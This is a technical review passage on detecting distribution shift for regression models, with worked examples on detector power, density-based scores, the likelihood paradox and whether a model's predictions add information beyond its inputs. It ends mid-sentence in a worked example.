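# Out-of-distribution detection for regression models: input-only detectors and detectors that also model the output

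## Regression models, shifted data and how detectors are judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising data that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. It matters because a trained model returns an answer for any input of the right format, usually without warning when the input is unlike anything in its training set. Researchers have studied the task mostly for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Regression models predict quantities, such as a price, the stiffness of a crystal, or the humidity at each point on a map. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) called OOD detection for regression "severely underexplored". Most detectors examine only the model's input. A smaller group also uses the output, on the argument that it can reveal some changes in the data that input-only detectors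 miss.

### True output, prediction and error

One example of a regression model is a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead from a single camera image. Collision warning, adaptive cruise control and automated emergency braking all depend on this distance (Reddy, 2026, *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*). Production cars get it from radar, laser scanners or paired cameras. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses a camera-based network in a simulated emergency braking system, where a second network sets the braking force from the estimated distance and the car's speed.

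Here x is the image and f is the network. The true output y is the actual gap, say 30 m, and the prediction ŷ = f(x) is what the network returns, say 28.5 m. The error is the difference between them, here 1.5 m. On the road, the software has x and ŷ but not y, so it cannot compute the error. The prediction is just a number of metres, whether the error is small or large. In *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) trained a network of this kind whose average error was 0.06 m on ordinary test images. In one simulated drive through heavier rain, its error passed 15 m.

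### Four kinds of shift

The training pairs (x, y) follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

In the driving example, p(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and p(y|x) describes the distances that go with a given image. Similarly, p(y) describes how often each distance occurs, and p(x|y) describes the images that a car at a given distance produces. Each of the four standard shifts changes one distribution in one of these pairs and leaves the other in that pair unchanged.

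*Covariate shift* means that p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The usual example is a network trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images look different, but darkness does not change the position of the car ahead. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list other causes, including fog, a blurred camera, and a car built for American roads being driven in Britain.

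*Target shift*, also known as label shift, means that p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose the training distances are spread evenly between 0 and 50 m, and the car is then driven in traffic jams where most gaps are under 10 m. A car 8 m away looks the same as it did in training, but distances this short are now much more common.

*Concept shift* means that p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues trace it to a change in what a label means. For example, if engineers start measuring distance from the front bumper instead of the camera, the same images are paired with distances a metre or two shorter.

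*Label concept shift* means that p(x|y) changes while p(y) stays the same. Cai and colleagues imagined new safety rules that change the size and shape of vehicles, and simulated this by doubling the size of the leading car. At 20 m, such a car fills about as much of the image as an ordinary car at 10 m, so the network tends to underestimate the distance.

The names of these shifts vary between papers. The 2021 paper lists three kinds and explains concept shift under the heading of label concept shift. *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2022) treats concept shift and label concept shift as separate kinds, for a total of four, and mostly uses "label shift" for target shift. Target shift is also called *prior probability shift*. Hodge and colleagues group label shift and concept shift together as "semantic"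 shifts.

The kinds of shift also overlap. Suppose the car ahead is either near or far and looks either large or small in the image. A near car looks large 90% of the time and a far one 10% of the time. In training, half the cars are near, so large cars appear in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of images. In the traffic jam, 90% are near, and the share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This is pure target shift, since p(x|y) stays the same, but both p(x) and p(y|x) change. The probability that a large car is near rises from 0.90 in training to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, in the jam. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that the distributions a definition leaves out are often not discussed in the literature. Of the four definitions, only that of concept shift rules out a change in p(x).

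*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves that the training distribution does not determine p(y|x) for inputs outside its support, the region where it places any probability. If no training image contains snow, more such training data cannot show whether p(y|x) stays the same for snowy images. Calling snow a covariate shift therefore relies on knowledge from outside the data, namely that snow does not change how far away a car is.

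### From a score to an alarm

A detector computes a numerical score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score should be higher for data less like the training data. One example is the distance from a new image to the most similar training image. An *input-only detector* computes its score from x alone and is built without using outputs or the regression model. A *joint detector* computes its score by comparing the pair (x, ŷ), or (x, y) when the true output is available, with the training pairs.

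The *false-alarm rate* is the share of unshifted cases that trigger an alarm. *Detection power* is the probability of an alarm when there is a shift, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose five ordinary images score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five images from a rainstorm score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Moving the threshold trades one quantity against the other:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection power |
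|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 5.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| 3.5 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a rain image, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case, here an ordinary image. The rain image scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. A score unrelated to the shift has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

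AUROC is convenient for comparing scores, but it averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones that no one would accept in a car. The simulated braking system processes an image every 50 milliseconds, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. Hodge and colleagues therefore advise engineers to specify a detector's required false-positive rate (the false-alarm rate) at a stated true-positive rate (the power).

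Engineers can set the threshold without any shifted images. They hold back n ordinary images, score them, and count the number k that score at least as high as a new image. The conformal p-value is then (k + 1)/(n + 1). If new ordinary images come from the same distribution as the held-back ones, raising an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that this property holds for OOD scores in general. There is no such guarantee for power, which depends on the shift.

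So far the detector has judged one image at a time, but it can also judge a batch, which is a different problem. Cai and colleagues (2022) distinguish dataset shift, a difference between two distributions, from OOD detection, which means determining whether a single test instance comes from the training distribution. In the traffic jam example, if training distances are uniform between 0 and 50 m, about 20 of every 100 independent images should show a gap under 10 m, with a standard deviation of about 4. A batch with 80 such images is overwhelming evidence of a shift, even though no single image in it is unusual. A detector that judges each image separately has little evidence of this shift, whatever score it uses.

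### Shifted data and wrong predictions

People usually want an OOD detector because they fear bad predictions. But shift detection differs from failure detection, which means flagging predictions with large errors whether or not the data have shifted. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, called failure detection "out-of-model-scope detection" and argued that it is the one safety engineers should care about. Shift and large errors can each occur without the other. The network may estimate the distance well at dusk, although it trained only on midday images. It may also misjudge the distance to an oddly shaped trailer on a sunny day, in an image that otherwise resembles thousands of training images.

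Guérin and colleagues worked with image classifiers. When they brightened the test photographs by a factor of two, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged every brightened photograph would detect the shift perfectly, but it would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. In regression, a continuous prediction is almost never exactly right, so someone also has to decide how many metres of error count as a failure.

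A regression model's error does not always rise when the data shift. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) trained networks to predict properties of crystals and held out groups of materials by composition or structure, such as all nitrides or all cubic crystals. The average error was larger on the held-out group than on familiar materials in 153 of their 264 test settings, but not in the other 111. A detector that flagged nothing in those 111 settings would be judged to have failed at detecting shift, even though missing the shift would have done little harm to the user's average accuracy.

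Theory supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that the best possible score for separating shifted from unshifted inputs is the ratio of their densities, p_ood(x)/p_id(x). This ratio does not include the model's error or p(y|x). The paper then constructs a one-dimensional regression problem with three difficult regions: one where the true function oscillates fast, one with few training points, and one with very noisy outputs. The ideal shift detector flags the region with few training points. A rule that minimises the total error of the accepted predictions rejects the noisy region, while a rule that minimises only the avoidable part of the error rejects the places where the predictor departs from the true function. Every density in this example is known exactly, so better estimation would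 not remove these differences.

For a batch or a stream of data, a third possible target is the *harmful* shift, which *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines as a change that degrades a model's performance too far below its normal level. A statistic computed without true outputs can easily fail to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models pretrained for tabular data, describes a statistic that avoided a false alarm on only half of the harmless shifts on average. Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence raised that share to 83%, but lowered the detection of harmful shifts from 80% to 77%.

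Papers do not always keep these distinctions in their terminology. Raonić and colleagues label an input OOD when its score falls on the wrong side of a cutoff, but judge the label by the size of the prediction error, so an "OOD" input with a small error counts as a mistake. Their results are therefore evidence about failure detection, and about shift detection only to the extent that large errors and shifts coincide in their data.

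### What a classifier provides and a regression model does not

Many standard detectors use the scores a classifier gives to each class. The classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A network that sorts vehicles might return 0.97 for "car", 0.02 for "truck" and 0.01 for "bus" on a clear image, and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 on a strange one. The simplest detector flags an input when its largest probability is low. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) describes two refinements. The energy score uses the logits directly, while ODIN rescales them and slightly perturbs the input to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data.

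A regression network that estimates distance might output 23.4 m. That number doesn't indicate how confident the network is, and unlike a classifier, the network has no class probabilities that could become more evenly spread when it is uncertain. *SDE-Net* (2020) found few earlier studies of OOD detection for regression and attributed the difficulty to outputs being continuous and unbounded. The methods it compared measured how much repeated predictions for the same input varied, which requires a model that can produce several different predictions.

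Detectors can also use a network's internal features instead of its output, but training a classifier shapes these features too, because it learns to group inputs by class. Yu and colleagues applied 15 detectors, many developed for image classifiers, to the features of their crystal networks. They had to remove the logit-based component of one detector because a regression network has no logits. The best detector reached a mean AUROC of 0.531, which shows that the standard tools transferred badly. This does not establish that regression was the reason, because the benchmark included no classifiers trained on the same crystals.

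Most regression models do not have an output structured much like a classifier's, but a model can be built with one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for classifier detectors, tested three simple detectors on a network of this kind that estimates age from photographs of faces. On every OOD dataset, at least one of the three beat random guessing by 10%. The distance network could similarly divide the range from 0 to 50 m into fifty bins and return a probability for each.

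### The claim about outputs

Cai and colleagues argued in 2021 that most OOD detectors use a network's inputs but ignore its outputs, and may therefore miss some kinds of shift, particularly shifts in the distribution of the output. In the traffic jam, for example, every image looks ordinary and only the mix of distances has changed.

The claim is plausible, but "output" is ambiguous. Target shift is a change in the distribution of the true output y, whereas a detector in a moving car has only the prediction ŷ. A change in p(y) can also change the distribution of the inputs, as the share of images with large cars showed, so an input-only detector may be able to detect it. The 2021 paper proposed a detector that uses both input and output, but reported no significant improvement over input-only methods in its braking experiments.

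## What detectors that read only the input measure, and what they miss

An input-only detector usually scores an input by its density, its reconstruction error or its distance to the training points. These scores measure how unusual the input is overall, so they are poor at detecting a shift that affects only a small part of it. Density is also unreliable for images, because models often give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones.

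### Density, reconstruction error and distance

A density detector fits a model p(x) to the training inputs and uses −log p(x) as its score, so it flags inputs where the density is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994. The reasoning is that a predictor probably saw too few examples in a low-density region to be reliable there (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*).

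For images the density model is often a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that maps x to a vector z of the same length. Training pushes the z-vectors of the training data towards a standard normal distribution, whose density p_Z has a simple formula. The density of the input is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|.

The last term accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around x. Papers on flows usually call p(x) the likelihood of x.

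A reconstruction detector degrades the input, lets a network trained on ordinary inputs restore it, and measures the difference. An autoencoder does this by squeezing the input through a narrow layer and expanding it again. A diffusion model uses noise instead. It mixes the input with random noise ε to get αx + βε, and a denoising network D estimates the clean input from the mixture. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, define the score as

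s(x) = E‖D(αx + βε) − x‖²,

averaged over noise draws and noise levels. A high score triggers the alarm, on the assumption that the network restores only the kind of input it was trained on.

That assumption can fail even for an ideal denoiser. Suppose every training input is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the noise is so heavy that the denoiser cannot distinguish them. Its best guess is then close to 0, which is wrong by about 1 for a training input but nearly perfect for a new input of 0. Javid and colleagues prove a general version, with training data on two parallel sheets and new data midway between them. They also show that the average error on new data minus the average error on familiar data is the sum of two terms. The first measures the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative. The second measures how much harder the new data are to denoise, and is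 negative when they are easier. If the second term is negative enough to outweigh the first, the detector ranks the new data as more familiar than the training data.

A distance detector stores the training inputs and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest one, or to the k-th nearest so that one odd training point does not decide the result. It needs no generative model, but someone has to choose the distance measure. Moving a car a few pixels sideways can change an image's pixels more than replacing the car with a van, so engineers often compare features from a network trained on other images. An early comparison cited by Nalisnick and colleagues found that two kinds of deep generative model beat nearest neighbours only when known outliers were available for tuning.

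### Dilution

Suppose the input x consists of 100 independent numbers, each standard normal in training, and the regression model uses only the first, so f(x) = x₁. After training, the mean of x₁ rises from 0 to 3.

For this training distribution, log p(x) is a constant minus half the squared length ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x₁₀₀², so low density means large squared length. The distance from x to the average training input is ‖x‖. Reconstruction error also grows with squared length. If α² + β² = 1, the ideal denoiser multiplies the noisy input by α, and its expected squared error is β⁴‖x‖² + 100α²β². All these scores therefore rank inputs by squared length.

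In training, the squared length has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14, and it exceeds 124.3 in 5% of cases. The shift adds 3² = 9 to the mean, well under one standard deviation. An alarm threshold of 124.3 catches only about 16% of shifted inputs, because random variation in the 99 unshifted coordinates obscures the change.

The prediction ŷ = x₁ has none of that extra variation. A test that raises an alarm when |ŷ| exceeds 1.96 also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it catches about 85% of shifted inputs. If one of the unused coordinates shifts by 3 instead, the squared-length test still catches 16% of shifted inputs. The prediction does not change, so the test on ŷ raises an alarm for only 5% of them, which is its false-alarm rate.

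The input does contain the necessary information. A detector designed for a rise in x₁ could raise an alarm whenever x₁ exceeded 1.645, and would catch about 91% of the shifted inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false-alarm rate does better, since the log density ratio, 3x₁ − 4.5, depends only on x₁. The squared length does worse because it spreads its power over every direction in which the data might move. A compromise is to check each coordinate separately and raise an alarm if any exceeds about 3.47 in absolute value, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

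| Test, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Power if the used coordinate shifts | Power if an unused coordinate shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of x | 16% | 16% |
| Largest coordinate of x | 35% | 35% |
| Prediction, two-sided | 85% | 5% |
| Shifted coordinate, direction known in advance | 91% | 91% |

Dilution gets worse as the number of input coordinates grows. With 10 coordinates, the squared length detects about half of the inputs shifted in this way, and with 1,000 it detects about 7%. Even a 32 × 32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers, but the comparison is loose because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

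The ranking reverses when a shift affects the whole input. If the mean of every coordinate rises by 1, the squared length detects nearly all shifted inputs, while the test on the prediction detects about 17% of them. A generic input score is therefore better suited to fog or sensor noise, which alter most of an image, than to a change in one small feature that the regression model depends on. Neither tests on x nor any other detectors that work without true outputs can detect pure concept shift, in which p(x) stays the same.

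### The likelihood paradox

Dilution weakens a density score, but the score can also be higher for out-of-distribution inputs than for in-distribution ones. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow on small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), then tested it on photographs of house numbers (SVHN). They measured density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so lower figures mean higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Over 3,072 values, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit is a factor of two in density. A flow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) likewise assigned higher density to handwritten digits (MNIST), which averaged 1.83 bits per dimension against 2.96 for clothing.

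A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but the reverse did not happen when the flow was trained on house numbers. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, and averaging five separately trained flows did not remove it. The CIFAR-10 flow gave its highest density to images of a single colour.

The 100-coordinate example shows how this can happen even with a perfect density model. The density is highest at x = 0, but the squared length of a training input lies between 74 and 130 in 95% of cases, so inputs near zero practically never occur. If every coordinate shrinks to half its usual size, the squared length drops to about 25 and the density rises, so a detector that flags low-density inputs misses the change.

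Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar pattern in the photographs. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's house numbers vary less around them in all three colour channels. They write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. An approximation for a simplified type of flow predicts that the less varied data receive the higher density, whatever the flow's parameters. When they reduced the variance of images by fading them towards grey, the density rose as predicted.

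Entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, gives a more general account. The average log density that a model p assigns to data from another distribution q is

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p),

where H(q) is the entropy of q and KL(q‖p) is a non-negative measure of the mismatch between q and p. Data from a narrow distribution, such as plain images, have low entropy. This can outweigh a large mismatch. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, attribute the paradox to this difference in entropy. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) points to another cause, namely that training by likelihood is most sensitive to the directions in which the data vary least. In a normal distribution, a deviation of 0.1 along a direction with standard deviation 0.01 lowers the density as much as a deviation of 10 along one with standard deviation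 1.

A flow can also give unfamiliar images high density because it learns pixel patterns common to most images. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines the layers of flows, where some pixels are transformed using values computed from the others. The density is high when a layer can predict the pixels it transforms. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any picture, so a flow trained on clothing also predicts the pixels of handwritten digits well. Narrowing the flow's internal networks made this shortcut harder to use, and the flow then gave clothing higher density than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on celebrity faces (CelebA), but it still gave house numbers slightly higher density than faces.

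Kirichenko and colleagues had more success when they replaced the pixels with features from a network trained to classify photographs. A flow trained on the CIFAR-10 features reached an AUROC of 0.73 against house numbers, and flows trained on the features of house numbers or faces came close to 1. On tables of measurements, flows gave familiar data a higher density than unfamiliar data without this change. This is encouraging for regression, where the input is often such a table, and it means that the paradox seen with photographs does not necessarily occur with other kinds of data.

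*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises a more basic objection, which is that density depends on the coordinates used to record the data. If an invertible function g re-encodes x as g(x), the new density is p(x) divided by |det(∂g/∂x)|. Suppose a pixel's brightness b is uniform between 0 and 1, so no value is more unusual than another. If the camera stores s = √b, the density of s is 2s. A stored value of 0.9 then has nine times the density of a stored value of 0.1, even though s and b contain the same information.

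They prove that a suitable re-encoding can give the points any continuous densities above some fixed positive minimum, and hence nearly any ranking. In two or more dimensions, another re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A density threshold therefore depends on an assumption about the right way to record the input, which researchers seldom defend. The proofs do not show which images a particular flow will score wrongly.

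### Repairs and where they stand

One fix is to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing whether inputs belong to the typical set, the region that holds nearly all the probability. The score for a single input is the distance between its log density and the average log density of the training data. In the 100-coordinate example, this becomes a two-sided test on squared length, which easily catches the inputs that shrank by half.

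Two very different inputs can have the same density. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, give the example of the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has the length expected of five standard normal numbers. With 100 coordinates, the equivalent input has a first value of 10 and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is 100, so it passes a test for typical length, even though the regression model's prediction is ten standard deviations from its usual mean. Their method maps the input through a flow and back, which produces larger numerical errors for unfamiliar inputs, and adds a penalty for atypical length.

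A second fix divides p(x) by the density of a background distribution. Le Lan and Dinh favour this because re-encoding the data changes both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Ordinary density scoring is the special case where the background is uniform. Choosing the background is difficult because it amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test beats chance when the alternative is entirely unspecified. A related method, complexity correction, uses the size of the compressed image file to offset the high densities that simple images receive.

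*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that the flows never generate the images to which they give such high densities. Probability is density times volume, so a thin enough region can have a very high density and almost no probability. Suppose a model places 0.1% of its probability on a line-like region and the rest on a sheet-like one. If the line is 10,000 times narrower than the sheet in one direction and otherwise matches it, its density is about ten times higher, but only one generated sample in a thousand comes from it.

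Their detector therefore also estimates the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which an input can vary without leaving the high-density region. It raises an alarm if the density is low, or if the density is high and the dimension is low. Their AUROC figures use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate. An engineer without shifted data could not pick those pairs in advance, so the figures somewhat overstate how well the detector would perform in practice.

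The newest of these repairs, *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026), examines z instead of p(x). Its flow turns familiar images into standard normal noise, so the 3,072 numbers in a familiar image's z should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far their histogram is from the right shape. Another statistic measures how uneven their power spectrum is, because too uneven a spectrum would mean that the numbers are correlated. The detector converts each statistic to its rank among held-back familiar images and uses the higher rank as its score. A second set of held-back images fixes the threshold, and the paper proves that the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as these sets grow.

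The AUROC figures in the table come from Kamkari and colleagues (rows marked 2024) and from Bomatter and colleagues (rows marked 2026), who trained a different type of flow. "A → B" means the flow was trained on A and tested on detecting B.

| Score | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | CIFAR-10 → CelebA | SVHN → CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (2024) | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Likelihood ratio (2024) | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
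| Complexity correction (2024) | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Density and intrinsic dimension (2024) | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |
| Density (2026) | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.980 |
| Complexity correction (2026) | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.729 |
| Typicality (2026) | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.954 |
| Goodness of fit of z (2026) | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.986 |

Complexity correction and likelihood ratios were designed for cases like the one in the first column, and they lose much of plain density's accuracy in the last column, where plain density already worked well. The two best methods avoid this loss but still do poorly at telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. The goodness-of-fit test also has a known weakness, because its flow does not turn large areas of plain background into proper noise, even in familiar images. Estimating the intrinsic dimension takes too much computation for the most capable recent flows, according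 to Bomatter and colleagues, whereas their two statistics add almost no computation beyond that needed for z.

Other recent work combines density or reconstruction with a different signal. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) compares each input with stored training examples and distorts it more the less it resembles them, which lowers the density of unfamiliar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs still get lower densities than familiar ones even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image. This suggests that the detection comes mostly from the comparison with stored examples, which is in effect a distance score.

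Javid and colleagues add a measure of how strongly a denoising network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. Across 12 pairs of image collections, their combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method, 0.817 for an established reconstruction detector and 0.584 for plain likelihood. However, its AUROC was only 0.544 for detecting faces after training on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has more categories.

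Results from different papers are hard to compare. Plain likelihood scores 0.545 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN in that comparison, far above the 0.063 and 0.105 in the table. Image preparation can affect results more than the choice of method. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. Enlarging had made one collection blurry, and the detector could detect the blur.

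These benchmarks mostly replace one whole collection of images with another, so they barely test for dilution, which the repairs do not fix. When only x₁ shifts by 3 in the 100-coordinate example, the two-sided typicality test catches about 10% of shifted inputs, fewer than the 16% caught by plain density, because it reserves half of its false alarms for inputs whose norm is too small. The shift also leaves little evidence for a goodness-of-fit test. The largest of 100 standard normal numbers is typically about 2.5, so a single value near 3 hardly changes the histogram.

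## What the model's own prediction can and cannot add

Cai and colleagues argued that detectors that ignore a network's output may miss shifts in the distribution of that output. If "output" means the prediction ŷ, its distribution cannot change unless the distribution of the input x also changes, because a fixed regression model computes ŷ from x. The prediction can still make a shift easier to detect in practice, and it can show that the model has returned a value that doesn't fit its training data.

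### Why predictions cannot shift on their own

Let P be the distribution of inputs in training and Q their distribution in use. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event E:

TV(P, Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Any detector that judges one input at a time raises an alarm on some set E of inputs, so its false-alarm rate is P(E) and its power is Q(E). The power can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV(P, Q). In the simplified traffic example, large cars appear in 50% of training images and 82% of images from the jam, which gives a distance of 0.32. A detector that flags every large car reaches this limit, with a power of 82% at a false-alarm rate of 50%.

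Now write f(P) for the distribution of the predictions when the inputs follow P. The *data-processing inequality* states that

TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

To prove this, let B be any set of predictions, such as all distances under 10 m, and let E be the set of images for which f returns a value in B. A prediction is in B exactly when the input image is in E, so the probability of B under f(P) equals the probability of E under P, and the same is true for Q. The difference in the probability of B between f(P) and f(Q) therefore equals the difference in the probability of E between P and Q, which is at most TV(P, Q). This holds for every B, so TV(f(P), f(Q)) is also at most TV(P, Q). If P and Q are equal, TV(P, Q) is zero and the distribution of predictions cannot have shifted.

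Some models return random predictions, for example because they switch off random parts of the network at run time. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) also states the inequality for random functions. Once the random choices are fixed, the model is an ordinary function, so the proof applies. Averaging over the random choices preserves the inequality as long as they do not depend on x.

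*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) notes that distances which obey this inequality do not change under an invertible map. The map from x to the pair (x, f(x)) is invertible because the pair contains x. The distributions of the pairs therefore differ by exactly TV(P, Q), and the best possible detector that sees x and ŷ detects shift no better than the best one that sees only x.

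Real detectors are usually far from the best possible. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, a test on the squared length of x caught 16% of the shifted inputs, while a test on the prediction caught 85%. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives an argument that shows why this does not contradict the inequality. Anyone who has the original data can process it and then apply any rule designed for processed data, so the best decision from the original data is at least as good as the best decision from the processed data. The argument still holds when only some rules are permitted, provided that processing the data and then applying a permitted rule is itself permitted. A detector that may use only squared length fails this condition, because the squared length of x₁ is not the squared length of x. Van Rooyen leaves limits on computation to future work.

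The prediction is a useful summary of the input x because training has selected the features that matter for the task. Shifts in other features may not change the prediction.

The inequality assumes that the same f produced both sets of predictions, so it does not apply when the model itself has changed. If a software update makes the distance network report feet, the same image of a car 30 m away now produces a prediction of 98. A memory fault or an attacker who alters the network's weights can also change the predictions while the inputs stay the same. The tabular models in *When to Trust a PFN* read a set of labelled examples along with each query, so replacing those examples changes f even though the weights stay fixed. Predictions can also shift without a visible cause when the detector sees only some of the model's inputs. If the distance network also uses the car's speed and the detector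 sees only the image, a change in speed can shift the predictions while the images stay the same. If ŷ shifts and engineers have confirmed that the complete input has not, they should look for a fault in the software.

### Three meanings of "output shift"

"Output shift" can mean that the predictions shift, that the true outputs shift while p(x) stays fixed, or that a prediction disagrees with what the training pairs imply for its input.

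If the predictions of an unchanged model shift, its inputs have shifted too, though a particular input-only detector may miss the change. Consider a simple model that returns "near" for large cars and "far" for small ones. In the traffic jam, its share of "near" predictions rises from 50% to 82%, exactly matching the rise in the share of images with large cars. The target-shift experiment by Cai and colleagues also changed the inputs, because leaving distances between 15 and 45 m out of the training data removed every image of a car at those distances. The experiment therefore could not show whether a detector can find a shift confined to the output.

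The data-processing inequality also limits how much a target shift can change the inputs. Under target shift, p(x|y) is a fixed random map from distances to images, so the distribution of images can shift no more than the distribution of distances. In the traffic jam, the share of near cars rises by 0.40 and the share of large cars by 0.32. If images contained no information about distance, a target shift would not change their distribution, but no model could estimate distance from them either.

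If the true outputs shift while p(x) stays fixed, p(y|x) must have changed. No detector that sees only x and ŷ can detect this concept shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that p(x) determines the distribution of any statistic computed from x, so that distribution cannot change while p(x) stays fixed. The prediction ŷ is such a statistic, so the detector's power equals its false-alarm rate for any score and threshold.

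Experiments support the argument. In the same paper's tests of pure concept shift in two application domains, none of its monitoring measures changed in any time window. The paper also cites a benchmark evaluation by Lukats and colleagues, which found that detectors without access to true outputs cannot detect changes in p(y|x) unless p(x) also changes.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes changes in p(x) alone, in p(y|x) alone, and in both. Without true outputs, a detector can find only changes that involve p(x), and an alarm does not show whether p(y|x) has also changed.

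In the traffic example, suppose a detector correctly finds that 82% of the cars now look large. There could be a traffic jam in which 90% of the cars are near, in which case the simple near-or-far model is wrong 10% of the time, the same as in training. Or half the cars could still be near but vehicles have grown, so that every near car and 64% of far cars look large. The share of cars that look large is again 82%, but the model is now wrong 32% of the time because it calls the far cars that look large near. Both explanations produce the same distribution of x and ŷ.

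The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) says that it is infeasible to estimate a model's loss of performance without true outputs unless one adds assumptions. Here, an engineer would have to assume either that cars at a given distance look the same as before or that the mix of distances has not changed. True outputs that arrive later can settle the question.

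In its third meaning, "output shift" is when a single prediction ŷ falls outside the range of outputs that the training pairs make plausible for its input x. This can happen without any shift, since the regression model may have been wrong about that kind of input since training. Detecting it requires a model of which outputs go with which inputs, which an input-only detector lacks.

### A worked example

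Let x and y each be standard normal, with a correlation ρ of 0.95. The ideal prediction of y is 0.95x. The true output has a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 around that prediction, or a standard deviation of about 0.31.

The *squared Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a point lies from the centre of a normal distribution, taking into account the spread of each variable and the correlation between them. In this example it is

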